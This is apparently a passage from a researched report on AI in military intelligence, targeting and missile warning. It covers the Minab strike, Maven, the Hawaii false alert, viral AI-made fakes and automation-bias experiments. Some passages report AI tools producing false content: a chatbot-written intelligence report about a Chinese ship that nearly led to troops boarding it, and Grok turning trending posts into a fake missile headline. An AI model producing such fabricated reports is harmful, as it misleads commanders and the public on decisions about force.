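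AI's role is less certain. According to the same summary, some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error.

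These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. The allegation is that people stopped looking for old errors because they thought the software would find them. None of the accounts describes an AI system inventing a military base where there was a school. If the allegation is true, it would be both automation bias and a management failure, since someone should have told the staff what Maven could and could not check.

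The pace of the campaign made checking harder. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Spending an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 people working around the clock for a day. The school's entry, however, had been out of date for years, and analysts could have corrected it before the war.

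The Pentagon has not let outsiders check these explanations. In July, lawmakers demanded the results of an investigation that had begun in March (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to CNN reporting cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Until the findings are public, the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a contractor, a computer or another office.

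The kind of outdated record that led to the targeting error at Minab can also cause false warnings. If a database still lists a school as a missile base, trucks arriving there in a crisis may look like preparations for a launch. Software that watches for unusual movements could then describe the trucks accurately but misinterpret them as a sign of an attack.

### AI tools for intelligence reports

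The US military adopted AI quickly in 2026. In January, Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy and promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. According to a memo announcing the strategy, the goal was to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Hegseth argues that the United States must not make decisions more slowly than China or another adversary in a future war, and other officials repeated this argument to CNN.

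On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the announcement gave almost no details of the contracts. American officials told CNN that parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The analyst with the Chinese manifest may therefore have broken no rule by sending out the report.

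Maven is the largest publicly known system of this kind. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure long-term funding. Hudson also cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, adds that Claude and similar tools sifted this kind of data to flag possible targets for commanders. Identifying targets and warning of attacks are different tasks, but both involve drawing conclusions from the same mixture of images, intercepts and text.

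Some software already determines which events an analyst hears about first. Fortune (2024) describes a system that the CIA was using before 2024 to alert analysts outside working hours. The alerts told analysts that there was something to come in and look at, but left out what it was because that was classified. This restriction probably made the system safer, since analysts had to read the original material before forming a view. An analyst who gets a description of the event from a chatbot can form a view without reading that material.

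In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said the agency had begun to distribute intelligence products made entirely by software. A standard template labels them as made without human involvement. Such a label would have helped the officers who received the ship report, who apparently thought they were reading an analyst's judgement. But it doesn't show how often such products are wrong, and readers who see it every day may stop noticing it.

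Officials told CNN that AI had also put analysts under pressure to write faster. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools uncritically. This is an impression, and older officials have often complained about younger ones. But Defense One (2026) cites Wharton business school research in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

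### AI in missile warning

AI in missile warning mostly sorts signals and does not write prose. Machine learning, such as the Northrop Grumman software Agahi describes, can remove false tracks before anyone calls a conference, which would have spared officers some of the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Its typical error is to miss a real attack. Operators never see the tracks it deletes, so someone would have to regularly inspect a record of them to find out how many were real objects.

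The confidence-scoring software that the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking in September 2026 would link sensor warnings with written intelligence. A false report like the one about the Chinese ship could then affect how the software interprets sensor data.

In the earlier crisis example, one alarm raised the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 50 per cent. If the software had also taken in a false intelligence report that raised its starting estimate to 1 in 100, the same alarm would produce a score of about 91 per cent. The sensor data would be identical, but an officer who saw only the score could not tell that the report had raised it. Two separate figures, one from the sensors alone and one that included intelligence, would let the officer see the report's effect.

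Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop could not tell whether the United States was considering language models for its nuclear command systems. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* has since reported that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. That use could range from analysing warnings to summarising maintenance manuals, so the memo justifies little more than asking the Pentagon for details.

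### China and Russia

Much less is public about China. Besides the work on sensor fusion that Richter and Tom studied, China has shown signs of interest in using language models for intelligence. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the military's main research academy, had adapted an open model made by the American company Meta to collect and process intelligence. This research does not show that any Chinese unit depends on such a model for warnings.

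Russia has disclosed even less, and little is known about the software that interprets data from its new warning satellites. Russian intelligence has been familiar with the idea of machine assessments since RYaN, but this is not evidence that it uses them now.

The lack of information is itself dangerous. If a Chinese or Russian language model wrote a false report about an American ship, the United States would probably see only the response, such as aircraft taking off or a patrol changing course. American analysts would then have to explain that response without knowing about the mistake that caused it.

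### Whether AI has made reports less accurate

Intelligence analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots existed. The Yinhe report, like the report of 2026, was wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo. The errors at Minab also have a precedent in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when American aircraft killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military supply agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's current address. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

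The Decoder reports a related argument from Shanahan, who called targeting a dying career field that had declined over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. By 2017 it was already hard to find people for these jobs. Shanahan also saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. If the military lost the people who did this checking before it bought the software, removing the software would not restore them.

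AI might have prevented the error at Minab. A program that searched every relevant system could have found the analyst's 2019 note and compared it with the target list. Software can reread thousands of old entries every night, which people rarely have time to do. But in 2026 the note was in a separate system, and better access to data would have fixed that problem for human analysts too.

These points show that serious errors can happen without AI, but AI could still affect how many occur. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations like the one in the ship report were not an isolated problem in the intelligence community, but gave no figures. Journalists are also more likely to hear of a mistake, and to publish it, when AI is involved. Two reported incidents are therefore not enough to establish whether the error rate has gone up or down.

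The number of reports also matters, not only the error rate. Suppose a command issues 1,000 reports a month and 1 per cent of them, or ten, contain a serious error. If AI halves the error rate but lets the same staff issue 3,000 reports, 15 will contain a serious error. Each report would be more trustworthy, but commanders would receive more false alarms and checkers would have three times as much to read.

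To measure a change, an agency would need to select reports at random and have experienced reviewers compare each one with its original sources, without telling the reviewers whether AI helped write it. Counting only the corrections agencies issue would not work, because those include only the errors someone noticed, and after a scandal people look harder for mistakes in AI-written reports than in others.

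The sample would have to be large. If p₁ is the error rate of reports written without AI and p₂ the rate of those written with it, a standard formula for the number of reports needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of finding one that does not exist. To detect a rise from 1 error in 100 reports to 2 in 100, reviewers would have to check about 2,300 reports of each kind. For a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 of each. An agency could therefore learn fairly soon whether AI had changed the number of ordinary factual errors, but it might take years to learn this about errors serious enough to send troops towards a foreign ship.

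A fair comparison must also account for what the reports are about. AI-written reports will look accurate if analysts use chatbots mostly for routine summaries, which are easy, but the tools will look worse than they are if analysts turn to them when short of time in a crisis. Giving the tools to randomly chosen teams first would solve this. Because the Pentagon's adoption was decentralised, some commands received the tools earlier than others. Comparing those commands with the rest is a weaker substitute, since they may also differ in other ways.

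Reviewers would also need to record how far each false report went. Hart and Goldwater could judge the missile warning system partly because officers had counted how many warnings led to each level of conference. A similar count for intelligence reports would show how many false ones a colleague corrected, how many reached a commander and how many caused forces to move. If errors were no more common in AI-written reports than in others but reached commanders twice as often, that would support the suspicion that the polished form of these reports makes their errors harder to catch.

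Much of the evidence for such a study may not survive. As Wilkinson explains, the National Archives tells agencies to keep a record of AI use when they rely on the results for a decision or in official business, but each agency decides when that applies. The analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers would show whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link or misread an ambiguous document. It is not publicly known whether anyone kept them.

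## False alarms that reach the public: Hawaii in 2018 and AI-made reports since

The false report about the Chinese ship stayed inside the US military, and the public heard of it only months later. A false public alert reaches residents, leaders and foreign governments at the same time, and officials have to correct it publicly. In the best-documented example, on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned people across the islands through their phones, televisions and radios that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to withdraw the warning through the same channels.

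No AI wrote the Hawaii alert, which an officer picked from a menu of fixed templates. The false AI-made reports of later years spread without any agency sending them, so anyone could start one, but governments had less reason to believe them.

### A drill with the wrong words

North Korea tested several intercontinental missiles in 2017, and Hawaii began rehearsing for an attack. Two officials reconstructed how one rehearsal went wrong. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) was a report to the state.

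The night supervisor decided to hold an unannounced drill during the 8 a.m. shift change, when responding would be hardest. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the officers going home, and so was not in the room to oversee the ones who had just arrived. At about 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the watch room, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would tell Hawaii about a real missile, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill" in between.

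Wiley blamed the supervisor for departing from the drill script, but Oliveira's account suggests that the script was also flawed. The supervisor had recorded the message from the agency's checklist manual, and Oliveira recommended removing "real world" and "this is not a drill" from the practice version. If the manual did contain those words, another supervisor could have played the same contradictory message.

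The officer at the alert terminal said afterwards that he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise". He later told the Associated Press that a colleague had put the call on the loudspeaker partway through, which would explain why he missed the opening words but not the closing ones. The software listed "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert" in the same drop-down menu, and he chose the second. He then clicked yes when a prompt asked "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", wording that was the same for tests and real alerts.

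Governor David Ige first said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button" (Fortune, 2018). But the officer said in his statement that he had acted deliberately because he thought the threat was real. Wiley could not fully judge the officer's credibility because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, but pointed out that he had correctly remembered the stray sentence. The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, accepted the officer's version. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) of the US public health agency CDC quote the passage. According to Oliveira, the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

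The explanations call for different repairs. A clearer menu can prevent a slip of the mouse, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will click yes even if the prompt uses Oliveira's proposed wording, "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the message, because nobody else on duty thought the threat was real.

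The agency had also repeated a mistake that NORAD made in 1979, when NORAD tested software on the system that warned of real attacks. During the drill, Hawaii's officers only pretended to sound the sirens, cut the power and close the steel doors, but they used the real alert software, which was supposed to send a test message only to a federal gateway. Live and test alerts shared one interface and one login, though Wiley found that other agencies commonly kept them separate.

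The agency had installed this software only in mid-December, and many of the staff thought their training inadequate. Officers had nevertheless completed the missile checklist successfully 26 times. That record is limited evidence of reliability, because a procedure that failed one time in twenty would have about a one in four chance of getting through 26 drills without a failure.

Once the alert was sent, nobody could stop it. Phone companies and most broadcasters passed it on within seconds, and McGinnis said the system gives them no discretion to question a message. A few stations did not relay the alert because they had not set their equipment to forward such alerts automatically. The FCC treated those settings as a fault to correct, which makes sense for a real attack but leaves fewer places where a false alert might stop.

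The phone message read, "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The television version also stated that US Pacific Command had detected the threat, but Pacific Command had detected nothing. Somebody had written that sentence in advance, as part of a template for a real attack. A viewer who wondered where the warning came from would have found a specific and plausible answer.

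### Thirty-eight minutes

The officers learned what had happened at about 8:08, when the alert sounded on the phone of the man who had sent it. A minute later the governor knew that it was false. At 8:10 the agency's director told Pacific Command that there was no missile, "confirming what Pacific Command already knew", in Wiley's words. NORAD had seen no threat either. The false message came from a state office and never passed through the military's sensors or computers, so its officers had nothing misleading to interpret.

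Most of the delay therefore came after officials knew the truth. The timelines that Wiley and Oliveira compiled divide it roughly as follows.

| Time | What the agency was doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:09 | Discovering the error | 2 |
| 8:09 to 8:26 | Telling officials and broadcasters, stopping further copies, posting online | 17 |
| 8:26 to 8:31 | Trying to reach the federal emergency agency and choosing a type of message | 5 |
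| 8:31 to 8:45 | Writing and sending the correction | 14 |

At 8:12 a colleague told the officer to cancel the alert. He sat without responding, so another officer took his mouse and cancelled it. The cancellation stopped the message from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range, but the software did not send an all-clear to people who had already read it.

Hawaii's emergency management agency had not prepared an all-clear message for a false alarm. Its 20-step checklist ended with what to do if Pacific Command decided that a missile would miss, or if the expected time of impact passed, but had no step for an alert sent when there was no missile. Oliveira found that the agency's planning staff had already noticed the need for an all-clear message, and that the long delay would not have happened if someone had written the procedure in the preceding two months.

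State officials blamed much of the delay on the need for federal permission. In its statement that day, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it had sent the correction after getting authorisation from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). But FEMA replied that the state had needed no approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). Once staff reached someone at FEMA, they agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds. The mistaken belief directly added about five minutes to the delay, and perhaps more if it discouraged anyone from trying earlier. It cannot account for the last 14 minutes, which neither Wiley nor Oliveira explains.

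Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, checked with officials and tweeted at 8:19 that the alarm was false. The agency posted a denial at 8:20. The governor followed at 8:24, and later said he had not known his Twitter password. A missile from North Korea would have given people about 12 to 15 minutes of warning, so the agency's first public denial appeared around the time they expected the impact. The correction reached their phones more than twenty minutes later.

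The alert also made the error harder to correct. So many frightened residents called the agency that some calls did not get through, and staff spent time answering the others one by one.

### What residents believed and did

Richard Ling and Brett Oppegaard surveyed 418 people about the alert. At first, 28 per cent believed it, 45 per cent were unsure and 27 per cent did not believe it. Many respondents looked for a second source, much as a duty officer would.

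Two studies give different impressions of how many people took shelter. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, coded media interviews with 207 people and found that 136 took protective action. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*. Most of their respondents looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

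The results differ partly because the studies defined protective action differently. Gissing and Avci included phoning relatives and packing emergency supplies. Their three categories that involved looking for shelter total 70 people, about a third of the sample. Both samples are also skewed. Journalists prefer people with dramatic stories, while the volunteers DeYoung and colleagues recruited through email and social media may be unusually inclined to check things online.

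Researchers from the University of Delaware interviewed more than 80 residents and tourists. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that they too found more people searching for confirmation than they had expected. Many had been frightened, but the university said the most common reaction was confusion.

The checks people made varied in quality. Some reasonably dismissed the alert because they heard no sirens, which a real attack should have set off. But some sirens did sound, and television stations were broadcasting the agency's message, so residents who turned on the television to check the alert could see the same message again. Gissing and Avci also found 36 people who had trusted the alert because of the tension with North Korea. A newspaper article a few weeks earlier had put the chance of war at 15 to 50 per cent. In terms of Bayes' rule, these people started from a high base rate.

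Murthy and colleagues describe a Twitter user who passed the alert back to the government, to the accounts of Pacific Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council. This did no harm, because Pacific Command knew the alert was false. But an office that monitored social media for signs of an attack, and did not know about the drill, could have collected thousands of posts repeating the alert within minutes and found that they all agreed.

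The same researchers analysed 14,530 original tweets, 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, shared it, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards they also blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to take shelter, and doubted future warnings. The search was not limited by location, so some of these people were probably far from Hawaii.

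A larger study, described in the University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 users who probably lived in Hawaii, posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. During the alert, the anxiety in their tweets rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes, or about 9 per cent in total. Some users remained more anxious than usual for at least two days. About 35,000 people retweeted the early corrections, but some readers did not know whether to believe them.

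That last finding complicates any plan that relies on a quick denial. A correction on Twitter looks less authoritative than an official alert, and readers have to decide which one is wrong. DeYoung told the University of Georgia that false alarms do not generally make people ignore the next warning, but the respondents in Hawaii expected to trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning.

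### Repairs in Hawaii and a faster correction in Japan

Hawaii's agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and every test. It wrote a template for corrections, promised to tell supervisors about drills in advance, and asked its supplier to separate test messages from live ones more clearly. McGinnis's recommendations for the rest of the country included having agencies practice in a closed system and requiring them to correct a false alert over the same channels that carried it. In July 2018 the FCC began requiring broadcasters to report false alerts, which may give investigators the kind of count that NORAD lacked before 1980.

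Requiring a second signature delays the warning of a real attack by some seconds, which seems a small drawback when people would have perhaps 12 minutes to find shelter. But the requirement works only if the second officer forms a separate view, because two people who misheard the same phone call would approve the same mistake.

The three reports are less independent than they appear. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *Preparedness Report* (2018) agreed with all of Oliveira's findings, and the FCC drew on both documents for its final report. An agency spokesman told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the federal report closely mirrored the state's. The FCC also did its own work, interviewing many of the people involved and watching a demonstration of the software. But the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would have been.

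Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii proposed a more drastic remedy, a law barring states from issuing missile alerts and leaving them to the federal government. This would bring the alert closer to the people who have the sensors, but a federal office using the same menu could still send a false one.

Three days after the Hawaii alert, a news staff member at the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistakenly sent about 300,000 users of its news and disaster service a message that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile. NHK announced on its website within five minutes that the message was wrong, and the public reaction was much milder than in Hawaii.

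Much of the contrast probably comes from who sent the alerts. Newsrooms routinely correct their stories, and their editors need nobody's permission to do so. Hawaii's officers had repeatedly rehearsed sending the alert but never retracting it. NHK also reached fewer people and did not have to explain itself to several layers of government, so better procedure cannot account for all of the 33-minute difference in correction time.

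Some other agencies did not learn from Hawaii's false alarm. In January 2020, an officer in Ontario, Canada, was running a routine test at the start of a shift and accidentally sent an alert to televisions, radios and phones about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station.

### A fake explosion and a false headline

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a picture of a large cloud of smoke beside a building and claimed there had been an explosion at the Pentagon. The picture appeared to be AI-generated. Kertscher, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, pointed out that the building was not the Pentagon.

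The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that one account posted the image at 10:06. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared the picture with more than three million followers. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) reports that just two of the tweets drew over half a million views within a few hours.

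Share prices fell almost at once. The American market was down 0.26 per cent by 10:10, according to The Independent, and Business Today reports that the S&P 500 index fell to 0.29 per cent below its previous close. The dip lasted about ten minutes, according to The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*. Falls of that size are common, but the timing and the quick recovery suggest that the picture caused at least part of this one, and that some traders or their software sold before anyone had checked it.

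Michigan Public (2023) reports that the local fire department denied the story just before 10:30 in a joint statement with the Pentagon's protection force. That was about 20 minutes after the picture began to spread, a surprisingly long time for a claim that people in the building could have disproved by looking out of a window. Hawaii's agency, despite its confusion, had posted its first denial after 13 minutes.

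A chatbot wrote the next false report. On 4 April 2024, X (formerly Twitter) promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles" on its main feed. No such strike had happened. Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) attributes the headline to Grok, the chatbot built into the site.

France 24's *Musk's X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) explains that Grok wrote headlines from whatever was trending, and that users with verification badges had been posting the false story in large numbers. Grok turned their many repetitions of it into what looked like a news report. The Cube, a fact-checking team, found that a video shared with the story actually showed a Ukrainian strike on the port of Sevastopol in March. A language model in an intelligence office could make the same mistake as Grok if it were given four summaries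 of one faulty satellite reading.

The story was also plausible, because Israel had bombed an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus three days earlier and Iran had promised to retaliate. On 13 April, nine days after the false headline, Iran attacked Israel with hundreds of drones and missiles. Anyone who had dismissed the threat of an Iranian attack because the headline was false would have been badly wrong.

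Forgers can also impersonate an official, as Shanahan feared. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft. Several Indian news outlets carried it before fact-checkers matched the footage to an older press conference. The fake would have encouraged Indian viewers more than it frightened them. Overconfidence can also prolong a war, but the Indian air force had better sources than this video on how its own battles had gone.

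### From a public fake to the use of force

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear policy researcher, is among those who argue that AI-made material could move leaders towards force. The material would have to reach someone with authority who took it seriously. That person would then have to order a response, such as a higher alert or a strike, before anyone corrected the error. A step short of an attack would lead to one only if the other side noticed and responded in kind.

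There is no public evidence that the Pentagon picture, the Tel Aviv headline or the Chaudhry video persuaded anyone with that authority. The closest precedent dates from December 2016 and did not require AI. A website published an invented threat by an Israeli defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered, also on Twitter, that the threat was fictitious.

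| Case | Reached officials | Officials believed it | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Israeli threat, 2016 | Yes | One minister did | Replied with a nuclear reminder |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Yes | Only the officer who sent it | Corrected it |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Yes | No sign of it | Denied it |
| Tel Aviv headline, 2024 | Unclear | No sign of it | No known action |
| Pakistani spokesman video, 2025 | Unclear | No sign of it | No known action |

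Asif had real authority but apparently did not ask anyone in his own ministry whether the story was true. He moved no forces, and the two countries were not in a crisis with each other. Still, his tweet suggests that officials do not always wait for their intelligence services before responding to something they have read.

The false report about the Chinese ship came closer to military action than any of these, since troops were preparing to board. It was sent through secret channels in the format of an intelligence report. Commanders are probably much more willing to act on a document from their own analysts than on a post from a stranger. A public fake may therefore be most dangerous when somebody inside the government turns it into an intelligence report.

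The usual reply to Dumbacher's worry is that states rely on their own sensors. The Hawaii false alarm supports this reply, because Pacific Command knew that no missile was in the air and did not change its assessment when more than a million people were sent a terrifying message. The reply is close to decisive when the false claim is that missiles are flying towards a country with good early warning.

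Checking a report against satellites and radar is much less reliable for events that no satellite can see. If a fabricated recording had a president ordering an attack, satellites would have no heat signature to look for, and clear radar screens would show only that the attack had not started yet. Officials could look for intercepts or ask their agents, which might take hours. They could also ask the other government, but in a crisis they would have little reason to trust its denial.

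The reply also assumes that a state has good sensors. North Korea had far less early warning than the United States in January 2018. If its leaders already feared an American first strike, they might have wondered why Hawaii was telling its residents to take shelter. Defense Secretary James Mattis said that North Korea did not appear to have reacted, and its main newspaper mocked the alert as a "tragicomedy". That is reassuring about this one case, but if North Korea had taken the alert seriously, it would have had little else to go on, with few radars and no warning from Washington.

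Fake footage can mislead even people with good sensors when the readings are ambiguous. In the earlier crisis example, one sensor alarm left the chance of a real attack at about 50 per cent. Suppose footage of an attack then appears online, as it would on nine in ten days with a real attack. If fakes appear on one in ten crisis days without an attack, the footage multiplies the odds of a real attack by nine and raises the chance to about 90 per cent. If fakes appear on nine in ten of those days, the footage leaves the chance at about 50 per cent.

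Cheap image generators have presumably moved the world towards the second situation. A leader who still reacted to footage as in the first would be far too confident that an attack was happening. Ignoring all footage would protect a leader from forgeries, but the leader would then learn nothing from genuine pictures if the radar failed.

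## Experiments on how people respond to machine assessments

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's false warning. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement, can lead them to dismiss a true one. A fair test has to measure both mistakes.

Distrusting a machine can make people less restrained, because the machine may be reporting that nothing is wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

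### Twenty-five indicators and one score

The experiment closest to a machine-written first report is a small study from an undergraduate thesis. Its 113 participants judged five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first.

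One group saw only the indicators, and two others also saw a risk assessment based on them. Participants in those two groups thought the assessment came from a language model trained on military data, but the student had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. One group's assessments were reliable in all four crises, while the other group once saw an absurdly high risk for a quiet situation.

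In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI badly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The student reported percentages, and the numbers of people given here are the only ones that match those percentages and add up to 113. The main result depends on about eight extra launches. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups runs from 5 to 41 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

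Participants with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the risk. After four good assessments, they could reasonably suspect that the AI had detected a pattern they had missed. But its score was based on the same 25 indicators, so it was not independent confirmation.

Their decision to strike is harder to defend. Across the experiment, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent. By the arithmetic that earlier gave a threshold of 99 per cent, launching at 61 per cent makes sense only if a mistaken nuclear strike is no more than about one and a half times as bad as a mistaken delay. Few people would defend that ratio if asked directly. Even if the AI's score had been perfectly calibrated, one in three such strikes would have hit a country that was not about to attack.

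Seeing the AI fail once removed almost all of the effect. This fits a 2016 research review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that found more automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. It also suggests an inexpensive form of training, but the student did not test whether people who had seen the failure would then dismiss a true warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a system after a failure even if it was normally very reliable. Training that shows operators a failure might therefore reduce false alarms but increase missed attacks.

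Another gap in the thesis, which the student acknowledges, is that no group received the same assessment from a human analyst. Participants may therefore have deferred to the machine as they would to any expert adviser.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn compared human and machine advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft and had either seven or ten seconds for each.

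In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

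That curve is often useful as a warning about beginners, but it shows how often people changed their answers, including to match correct advice, which is a good use of AI. The peak of 25 per cent is therefore not a rate of automation bias. There is also little data at the top of the scale, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The model predicted individual choices barely better than the average rate of switching would have.

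A separate result more clearly supports teaching people about AI. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the algorithm's advice better, and their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

Participants switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still undergoing testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. They may have assumed that even an unfinished algorithm would do better than an inexperienced person.

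### Future officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The main analysis covered the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, but the trials counted include those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age and other differences, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

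Military education may explain the gap, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, whose score was close to chance and who therefore had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for this difference, although five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and with much less exposure to AI tools.

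Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is ordinarily sensible, but it did not help the cadets here because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally likely to be wrong. A real warning system's good test record could likewise make its rare false warnings more persuasive.

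Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from accepting incorrect advice did not keep them from rejecting correct advice.

These dismissal figures are probably too high. According to the paper, they count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice, and the paper's analysis contains 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, and the paper has 516. These totals are too large for the trials in which the AI agreed to have been excluded. If those trials were included, people who had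 already given the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice. The figures for accepting wrong advice are less affected, because only people who first disagreed with the AI can switch to its answer.

The design could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, as they might if filtering software deleted the track of a real missile.

There is less evidence from serving personnel. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's work with US military samples, in which some participants trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. These attitudes may not predict what the same people would do during an alarm. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, for a group that included military advisers. The participants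 discussed how group dynamics and machine outputs shape judgement, but the workshop did not measure how often they made either mistake.

### A president's fifteen minutes

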